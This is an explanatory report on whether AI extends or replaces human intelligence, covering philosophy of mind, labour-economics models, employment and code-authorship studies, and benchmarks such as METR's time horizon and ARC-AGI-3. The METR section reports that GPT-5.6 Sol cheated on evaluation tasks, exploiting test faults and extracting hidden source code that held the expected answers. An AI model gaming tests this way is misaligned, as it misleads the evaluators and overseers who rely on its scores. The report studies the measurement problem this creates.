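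Grace describes past automation and limits her explanation to the time before computers can act much like brains. If general-purpose systems rather than specialized tools took over most newly automated mental work, the pattern she describes would have ended.

### Intelligence drawn from human language

On the extension view, AI carries human intelligence further and could not exist without it. The 2026 paper *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence in Natural Intelligence* defends this view. It draws on Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how experience is structured. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* summarizes the paper.

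Wiltsche and Archer, in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, explain the idea with the example of a woman walking round a red car. Its shades and outlines keep changing as she moves, yet she sees one car throughout. When she notices a scratch and stops, she grasps the car as a thing with properties and can say that it is red, smooth and damaged. Her words express a structure already present in what she saw. According to the Microsoft summary, language contains "sedimented" structures of this kind, left behind by human understanding. A language model picks up these structures by learning the statistical relations between words, without ever having seen a car.

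This would explain why chatbots can discuss almost anything and still make things up. A person who writes that a car is undamaged can go and look at it, while a model on its own can only continue the text. Archer and Wiltsche accept that there is real intelligence in AI, though not the kind people have, and in *AI is Not Artificial* they present it as an extension of human intelligence rather than a rival.

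But something can depend on human intelligence and still compete with it. The legal translator learnt Spanish and law from other people, and she can take clients from her old teacher. Defenders of the extension view would answer that, unlike an AI, she has lived in the world the words describe.

John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, supports this answer. Searle imagines himself in a closed room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In Müller's summary, the argument's premises are that a computer only manipulates symbols by rule and that such manipulation doesn't produce meaning. Müller's account of computers helps explain the argument's appeal. The same row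 of switches, 1010110, can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey, depending on how people interpret it. Philosophers call a symbol's meaning "derived" when people have assigned it, and "original" when it doesn't come from anyone else, as with a person's own thoughts.

Critics of Searle reply that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man in it doesn't, or that a robot with sensors would connect the words to things. Searle answered that the sensors' signals would reach the man as more Chinese symbols. AI agents raise the same problem. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message gets a correction from outside its training text, although the correction arrives as text. Microsoft contrasts people, whom experience corrects, with systems that only extend text. That contrast is too simple for such agents unless its defenders can explain why this correction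 doesn't count.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived meaning. It argues that a system's states are about something if the system contains a finite structure, in silicon or living tissue, that produces correct and independent outputs over some subject. This settles the dispute by definition, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone on Searle's side. The paper also concedes that the structure's origin still matters for understanding, which it separates from knowing.

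### Language models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reach a similar view without drawing on Husserl. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, condenses information about supply and demand, so a buyer can act on it without knowing how the goods were made. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, losing some detail, and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a paper from the same collaboration, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

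On this account, the furniture maker's chatbot lets her use the work of many translators she will never meet. That is a fair description, but she still doesn't hire the translator in Valencia. Farrell and colleagues expect the models to automate tasks that only people could do before, and they recall that earlier technologies displaced clerks, typists and human computers. If a model is a cultural technology, it isn't a mind, but it can still take over work that used to need one.

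The comparison with libraries works less well for agents. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not become an intelligent agent, but they say that making large models bigger won't produce one. In their view, large models, unlike people and other animals, cannot perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, or set new goals. If a system built around a large model did all of this, their description would no longer fit it. Agents that use tools already act on the world and change their plans when a step fails. But Togelius observes that a language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. He compares the model to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes.

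### New combinations of concepts

The extension view is mostly about what AI is, but the Microsoft summary also makes a claim about what AI can do. It reports a "compositionality gap", meaning that language models do well on familiar patterns of reasoning but fail when they have to combine concepts in really new ways. It adds that larger models have improved much faster in fluency and recall of facts than in combining concepts. The summary regards the gap as a structural limit and not merely an engineering problem, arguing that people form new relations between concepts through an understanding of the world that the systems lack.

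An older argument of this kind has a different explanation. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their explanation was that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that the mind has rules for combining them. They thought neural networks lacked this structure and so were unsuitable as models of the mind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still don't combine concepts as systematically as people do. But Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might carry out the operations of a symbol system, as networks of brain cells might. If so, a network's failure to combine concepts systematically is evidence about its design and training, and doesn't show that no network could succeed.

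The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the models lack rules for combining symbols, engineers might solve the problem by adding those rules, even in a system that has never perceived anything. If the models lack contact with the world, adding rules shouldn't be enough. A system trained only on text would therefore be strong evidence against Microsoft's explanation if it combined new concepts as reliably as people do. To test this fairly, researchers would have to invent the concepts after the system's training ended, decide before the test what counts as a new combination, and give people the same problems. Benchmark scores are relevant to the claim only to the extent that the benchmarks meet these conditions.

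No result could refute the claim if its defenders answered every success by saying that the combination must already have been implicit in the language. By the same reasoning, one could dismiss most human ideas as implicit in what the people who had them had read.

Togelius takes a more cautious view. He thinks much of human creativity comes from recombining existing knowledge, and that a person who knew as much about peat bogs, polymerization and Paul Krugman as a language model does would keep making unexpected connections. Yet in April 2026 he could find few, if any, truly novel insights that came directly from language models. He says nobody knows why, or whether the limitation is fundamental. New proofs or discoveries by AI systems would count against his observation, and he has no theory of meaning that would require him to dismiss them. Farrell and colleagues are more hopeful, and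 think large models may reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual could see.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the terms people use to compare AI with themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls a 2023 conference where she questioned Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist whose safety report defines AI by tasks that require human intelligence. She asked him why he spoke of "superhuman" AI when the systems have no consciousness, feelings or moral intelligence. Bengio asked in return whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations.

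Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean having human qualities to a greater degree. Superman qualifies, in her view, because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but more deeply. Rockets fly and forklifts lift heavy things, but nobody calls them superhuman. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". Vallor thinks definitions like OpenAI's leave out whatever has no market price, such as playing with one's child, and lead people to see themselves as slow machines. When she tells an audience that ChatGPT only generates likely patterns of words, she expects someone to answer seriously that people do the same.

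Bengio could have replied that his definition only compares performance on tasks and implies nothing about other human qualities. Togelius calls chess programs superhuman without implying that they can feel grief, and Hayes and Ford, who wanted machines to amplify people, also used the word "superhuman". A system without feelings can translate a contract better than a person, so a definition based on performance needn't cover feelings such as love. Bengio's actual reply was weaker, because even if the brain is a computer, it doesn't follow that present AI systems perform the same computations. Vallor herself regards computational theories of the mind as respectable, though she thinks they are mistaken or incomplete.

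Vallor's example of play suggests a limit on replacement that doesn't depend on consciousness. If a father plays with his daughter partly to spend time with her, a machine that amuses her equally well doesn't produce the same result. By contrast, Vallor would happily leave tax forms to AI. People can still have reasons to cook when a machine can supply the meal. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote that people took up cooking again as a creative and social practice after the microwave oven arrived.

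Researchers could test Vallor's claim about how people see themselves. They could have some people read descriptions of "superhuman" AI and others read neutral descriptions of the same systems, then ask both groups how much they value care, play or moral judgement. If the answers didn't differ, that would count against her, although a short experiment could miss a slow change in the culture. Her evidence so far consists of encounters like the one with Bengio. Her description of AI as "dark inside" is harder to check, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

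### Kinds of intelligence as directions

Togelius rejects the question of whether people or machines are more intelligent, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity. He describes each kind of intelligence as a vector, an arrow with both a length and a direction. Symbolic planning, language models and human intelligence point in different directions, so a longer arrow need not reach further in the direction that matters to us. Togelius says that AI surpassed human intelligence long ago, many times, and also that "it never will". Machines overtook people at calculation and factual recall, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that any technology will have exactly the human vector. *Cognition spaces* (2026) takes a similarly broad view of intelligence, and finds cognitive processes in single cells, swarms and artificial neural networks as well as in people.

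Suppose, for example, that we score a legal translator and two machines on how well they explain what an unusual clause means for a particular client and how well they recall legal terms. The scores are invented.

| | Explaining | Recall | Angle from the translator's direction | Reach along the translator's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 6 | 4 | 0° | 7.2 |
| Machine A | 2 | 20 | 51° | 12.8 |
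| Machine B | 7 | 20 | 37° | 16.9 |

Machine A fits Togelius's picture well. It is far better than the translator at recall but much worse at explaining, so a client who needs both should keep the translator. Machine B's mix of abilities also differs clearly from hers, but it is better than her at both. A difference in kind therefore does not rule out replacement, because a machine surpasses a person by scoring higher on each ability that matters, even if its mix of abilities is different.

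The last column shows how a single summary figure can mislead. Togelius suggests that progress in one direction may count for little when we project it onto another. The projection measures how far one arrow reaches along the line of another. Projecting machine A's arrow onto the translator's gives (2 × 6 + 20 × 4) ÷ √(6² + 4²), or about 12.8. This is well above the translator's own 7.2, even though the machine scores only a third as much as she does at explaining, because its high recall outweighs that weakness. To find out whether it can replace her, we have to compare each score with what the job requires. If a job needs at least 5 for explaining and 3 for recall, the translator and machine B can do it, but machine A can't. If the explaining requirement is only 1, machine A can do it too.

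Togelius could fairly object that human intelligence has far more than two dimensions. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of beating a person on any given ability, and that the chances are independent. Its chance of winning on all of 100 abilities is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, which makes it more plausible that no machine will replace human intelligence as a whole. But a machine is much more likely to replace people in a job that needs only five of those abilities, since its chance of winning on all five is about 59 per cent. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because improving one ability often improves others. If tests showed that the abilities of AI systems nearly always rise together, a single number would describe them almost as well as a vector, and Togelius's picture would be much less useful.

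In addition to his geometric argument against replacement, Togelius gives a reason not to build machine B. He writes that we don't want AI that has all our abilities and is better at every one of them, "because we want to matter". He wouldn't need this reason if such a machine were impossible. He would prefer researchers to develop abilities that people lack, such as sensing the world through Wi-Fi reflections, or to automate work that nobody wants. One of his examples is high-frequency trading, which no person could do at that speed, but a machine that does it can still take business from people who trade slowly.

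## When machines take over human work

An employer can hand a task to a machine without deciding whether the machine thinks. Economists who study this usually use "substitute" to mean a machine that takes over tasks or an occupation, rather than human intelligence as a whole. In the simplest economic model of production, workers do not necessarily earn less when machines can replace them more easily.

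### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when prices change. If it is 2, firms use about 2 per cent more machines per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. Suppose an economy produces output Y from labour L and machines K:

Y = (0.5√L + 0.5√K)²

A square root is a power of ½, and for functions of this form the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ½) = 2. In a competitive market the wage equals the output added per unit of extra labour, which here is 0.5 × (0.5√L + 0.5√K) ÷ √L. With one unit of labour and one of machines, output is 1 and the wage is 0.50, so workers receive 50 per cent of output. If the stock of machines grows to 4, output rises to 2.25 and the wage to 0.75. Workers earn 50 per cent more than before, but labour's share falls to 0.75 ÷ 2.25, or 33 per cent, because the owners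 of the machines gain more.

The same fourfold increase in machines has different effects at other elasticities. In each row below, output starts at 1, the wage at 0.50 and labour's share at 50 per cent.

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 80% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.50 | 0.50 | 20% |

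Easy substitution therefore limits how much workers gain from additional machines, but it does not necessarily lower their wage. Even in the last row, where a machine can replace a worker anywhere, a worker still produces as much in an hour as before.

### Machines that take over tasks

In that calculation the economy gets more machines, but they can't do any new tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which machines displace people from particular tasks. Production consists of many tasks, each done by either people or machines. In a simple version, every task earns an equal share of income, so labour's share of income equals its share of the tasks. The wage is labour's share multiplied by output and divided by the number of workers.

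Suppose again that output is 1, there is one unit of labour, and people do half the tasks, so the wage is 0.50. Machines then take over tasks until people do only 20 per cent of them, and output rises by 20 per cent. The wage falls to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, less than half its old level. Output would have to rise to 2.5 times its original level to keep the wage at 0.50.

How much output rises depends on how much cheaper or better the machine is than the person. If a translation system costs only slightly less than a translator, an agency that switches to it saves almost nothing, and the economy gains little extra income to hire people for other work. New tasks for people can make up for the lost ones. If output rises 20 per cent, people would need to do about 42 per cent of the tasks to earn 0.50 again.

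Sometimes machines take over nearly all of an occupation. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century American undertaker who allegedly believed that a telephone operator was sending his customers' calls to her husband, a rival undertaker. Strowger invented an automatic switch, and the operator's job, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared.

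### The Turing Trap and the taxi drivers

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson favors augmenting workers over automating their jobs because automation changes who owns useful knowledge. Nobody can buy the knowledge in a worker's head or take it from her, he argues, so she can demand a good wage and some say in how the firm is run. Once a machine contains the same knowledge, its owner can sell it, copy it or keep it from others. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but people no longer needed for production would have little power to stop the owners from cutting them off. Wealth would also bring the owners political power, which would make the arrangement harder to change. Brynjolfsson calls this situation the Turing Trap because he thinks the ambition to build machines that imitate people leads to it.

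Brynjolfsson also thinks automation creates less value than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to herd the sheep, make the pots, weave the tunics and bleed the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but nothing like modern living standards or health, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Making these also gave people new tasks, and he cites an estimate that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In this thought experiment, however, the machines only do what people were already doing. If machines could also invent medicines and design aircraft, automation would create new goods too.

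Brynjolfsson's case for changing the incentives doesn't depend on this assumption. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and lower on long-term capital gains. If one business makes a billion dollars in profit with a thousand employees and another makes the same profit with none, the government collects payroll and income taxes on the first firm's wages and nothing comparable from the second. Brynjolfsson wants to remove this bias towards automation rather than slow the technology.

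Agrawal and colleagues replied that a technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the streets for a test called "The Knowledge". Navigation apps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the apps also let millions of ordinary drivers work for firms such as Uber and Lyft without knowing the streets.

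Agrawal and colleagues model work with two tasks, in this case navigating and driving. To use invented figures, suppose a driver who knows the streets produces trips worth £100 a day, anyone can earn £70 a day in other work, and a driver who doesn't know the streets is too slow to be worth hiring. An app then allows any driver to produce £88 a day after paying for the app. If three people in a town can drive and only one knows the streets, the other two gain up to £18 each and the skilled driver loses up to £12. Together they earn as much as £264, compared with at most £240 before. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. The Turing Trap would arise if the skilled driver were the only person available. The app would then open the work to nobody else, and a firm could push down her pay by threatening to adopt it.

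Whether workers gain as a group therefore depends on how many people lacked the automated skill but can do the rest of the job. It also depends on the model's assumptions that fares stay the same when three people drive instead of one and that the price of the app stays low. If one company owned the only app and charged each driver another £17 a day, the drivers would still earn £71 and take the work, but nearly all the gain would go to the company. Agrawal and colleagues are right that automation can help most workers, but the model doesn't resolve Brynjolfsson's worry about owners who control the knowledge everyone else needs.

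### When advice replaces learning

People other than workers can also lose when a machine does their thinking. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled how good advice from AI might reduce what a whole community knows. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances, and that each makes the other more useful. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds and shares work, but also how long she can wait for her money and how much risk she can bear.

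When a person studies how to invest her money, she learns about bonds in general and about which investments suit her own circumstances. Some of what she learns about bonds passes to other people, but she doesn't consider this benefit when she decides how hard to study. If an AI agent recommends investments that suit her circumstances, she can study less and still make a better decision than before, so relying on the agent is sensible. But she also adds less to the general knowledge that others draw on. The next generation starts with less of this knowledge, which makes studying less rewarding, so its members study even less.

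If people cut back their effort sharply when it becomes less rewarding, this process can eventually leave the community with either a large stock of general knowledge or none. Acemoglu and colleagues call the second outcome knowledge collapse. A more accurate AI makes collapse possible from a wider range of starting points, and beyond a certain accuracy collapse is the only outcome. People in the model are therefore best off in the long run with AI advice of moderate accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people have learnt always make them better off.

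The model's prediction that knowledge falls to zero depends partly on its assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI systems can generate some new knowledge without human effort, the community ends up with a small stock instead of none. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change its main results. This is a serious objection to the claim that knowledge would vanish, but a weaker one to the claim that it would gradually decline, because older people can pass on only what they once had a reason to learn, and younger people may prefer to ask the machine.

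The economist Rodrik considers collapse only a theoretical possibility for now, but he thinks the danger is real. The model implies a drastic policy. According to the MIT Stone Center, governments would first impose a temporary moratorium on agentic AI so that public knowledge could recover, and then permanently cap the accuracy of its advice. Nobody has measured how strongly such advice affects people's effort or where the threshold lies, so a regulator wouldn't yet know where to set the cap.

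Acemoglu and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Activity there fell as programmers took their questions to chatbots. This fits the model, but a count of posts is a poor measure of knowledge, because someone may have already answered many of the missing questions. To test the model, researchers would have to find out whether programmers now solve fewer unfamiliar problems and share fewer of the solutions. Experiments can test more directly whether individual users lose skill, which is a separate question.

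### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records offer a more direct test of whether AI substitutes for human labour. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up the tasks in each occupation.

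Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group of occupations, so the records contain no sign of mass job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in those two groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap.

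Firms achieved this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. In the simple task model, by contrast, everyone keeps working and the wage falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes well for knowledge that people have written down, such as the contents of a law or accounting course, and poorly for knowledge that comes with practice. New graduates have mostly the written kind. If this is right, a legal translator with twenty years' experience has less to fear than a graduate who hopes to become one, though the agency will still need someone with experience when she retires.

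Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. The exposure score measures what a language model could do in an occupation, and employers may not have used one. Highly exposed occupations also differ from others in many ways. When the team adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. It is unclear which figure is better. If employers need fewer graduates because AI can do what graduates learnt, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic harmed students' education, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

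The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate included zero. The ADP firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so their experience may not be typical.

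### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise at a distance and learn more slowly, so firms may prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work, the correlation between the rankings was 0.77.

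Lambert and Schindler found that high exposure to AI and high suitability for remote work, analyzed separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analyzed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank greatly and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found less junior hiring at firms that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs. However, because they measured the junior share of hires, they could have missed an effect of AI that reduced junior and senior hiring together.

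Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same adjustment to their payroll data, and the gap among young workers fell only from 18 to 15 percentage points. They also looked at occupations where AI exposure and remote work don't go together. Receptionists, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks have fairly high exposure to AI but mostly can't work from home, while family therapists can work remotely and have relatively low exposure. Young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, whether or not the work could be done remotely. This is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation, though some other feature of the exposed jobs could be responsible.

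The timing of the decline in junior hiring is hard to explain by AI alone. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. The New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, likewise dates the rise in youth unemployment to before AI spread rapidly. But the early start doesn't show what prolonged the decline. At ADP firms, the relative decline in occupations exposed to AI continued for more than three years after it had erased their pandemic boom, and interest rates, another possible cause, had by then stopped rising. Forked Lightning proposes that remote work and AI acted together, because remote work had split junior jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over.

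Other studies have mixed results. Temple University (2026) describes a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask that found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites researchers who found falls in hiring in the United States and Britain similar to those at the ADP firms. AI has probably contributed to the weak demand for young workers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

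### What people hand over to Claude

Exposure scores don't measure how people use AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues added usage data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. For its Economic Index, Anthropic had Claude sort conversations by task and label them "automative" if the user handed over the task, "augmentative" if the user worked on it with Claude's help, or neither. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these labels with changes in employment in more than 600 occupations. An occupation one standard deviation higher on automation lost about 10 per cent more of its workers aged 22 to 25. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment but was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Later releases of the data, from September 2025 to April 2026, gave similar results.

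We would expect this pattern if AI replaces beginners where people use it to automate. Remote work wouldn't obviously produce it. But the labels come from Claude, not an independent rater, and cover only people who use Claude. They also describe conversations, not what happened to anyone's job. If the furniture maker in Valencia asks Claude to translate her contract into Spanish, the conversation would probably be labeled automation, even if she would never have paid a translator. A senior translator who discusses difficult clauses with Claude may no longer need the junior colleague who used to help her, but her conversation would probably be labeled augmentation.

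### More code and more to review

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of who did what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double its engineers' output within a year. He chose to measure output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

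To measure AI's effect on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because early users were already more productive than their colleagues. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started, and kept rising with use. The company nearly doubled its output per engineer in April 2026, the tenth month. By then, according to the company's own labels, AI accounted for about 90 per cent of pull requests.

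People still had to check the code, and this became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not reverse or repair changes more often than before, which suggests that quality held up over this period but is weaker evidence that reviewers still understood what they approved. In terms of the task model, machines took over most of the writing, reviewing became a larger share of people's remaining work, and then machines began to take over the reviewing too.

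The study can't show how large the effect of AI was, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so its gains are probably near the upper end of what firms can expect. Developers who know that managers are counting pull requests may find ways to produce more of them, though He and colleagues found that the additional ones were larger on average. Doubling the number of code changes also doesn't mean that customers received twice as much useful software.

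### AI-written code at AI companies

As Rohde notes in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), Anthropic has reported that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code for its programming tool Claude Code. The figure is self-reported and covers only the writing of code, which is one part of developing AI. A researcher may choose the question, have Claude write the code for the experiment, and then decide whether to believe the result. Counting code leaves out most of that researcher's work. The figure also does not show whether Anthropic's programmers now do less work or have moved to other tasks.

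Rohde warns that managers may see such output and wrongly conclude that they no longer need the people who understand the system. Rohde offers no new data, but the hurried reviews in the study by He and colleagues show how a company could lose that understanding while its output rises.

An outside count of public code gives a lower figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers, and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share with traceable signs of AI authorship rose from zero in early 2024 to 17 per cent at the end of the study. The two figures are compatible, because Anthropic's covers a single product and programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished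 once the analysis weighted the results by contributor. That suggests a few very active contributors account for most of the unreviewed code. An outsider with access to AI companies' private records could run the same count on them and ask the companies' researchers to explain the changes they had approved.

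## Tests that use people as the yardstick for AI

Payroll data and counts of code show how much work people hand to AI, but not how well AI does it. To measure quality, researchers give AI systems tasks that people have done and compare the results. The score can depend on which tasks they choose, which people they use for comparison and what they count as success. Most of these tests measure substitution in the result sense, one task at a time, and don't show whether anyone lost work to AI.

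### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares AI systems with people by how long their tasks take a person. A system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files contains a list of commands. A 56-minute task involves writing a program to convert data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task requires a thirtyfold increase in the speed of a program that tests trading strategies.

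Kwa and colleagues first had professionals with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks against the clock. They took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

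p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

h is the 50 per cent horizon, because p is ½ when t equals h. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × (¼)^(1/β).

METR (2026) puts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. If β is about 0.6, the formula gives an 80 per cent horizon of 71 minutes, close to the roughly 70 minutes that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports from METR's data. An employer who can tolerate one failure in five could therefore hand over tasks of only about an hour.

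The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a system can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could safely delegate the first group if it knew in advance which tasks belonged to it.

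The comparison also depends on which people are timed. On real repairs to METR's software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that takes a contractor nine hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and just under two hours. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, so a long horizon is better evidence about whether an agent can replace a newcomer than about whether it can replace someone who knows the project.

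When METR (2026) expanded its test set to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. The horizon of leading models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 in the combined old and new data, and about every 89 days from 2024 in the new data alone.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

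The measure becomes less reliable as models improve, because METR has few long tasks and few people have done them. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR's analysis suggests that four in five estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

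OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a further problem. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

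| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts attempts in which the model took a short cut as failures. This makes sense if the question is whether an employer could rely on the model, since a programmer who copied the answer would not have done the job. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a short cut. Counting these attempts as successes credits Sol with work it never did. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

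METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR therefore had to interpret the time horizon using a trend that this measure was supposed to help establish.

### Games that people can learn without instructions

METR mostly uses tasks that resemble professional work, while the ARC Prize Foundation looks for tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI systems find hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do and how to win. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them complete every level the first time they see it.

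The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for only the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, it earns (10 ÷ 20)², or 25 per cent, for that level. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar gap. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), panels of people solved every task, but the average individual solved 60 per cent. A machine that scores 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is either as good as a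 person or far behind people, depending on whether we compare it with the average individual or with the panels.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, a figure cited by Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

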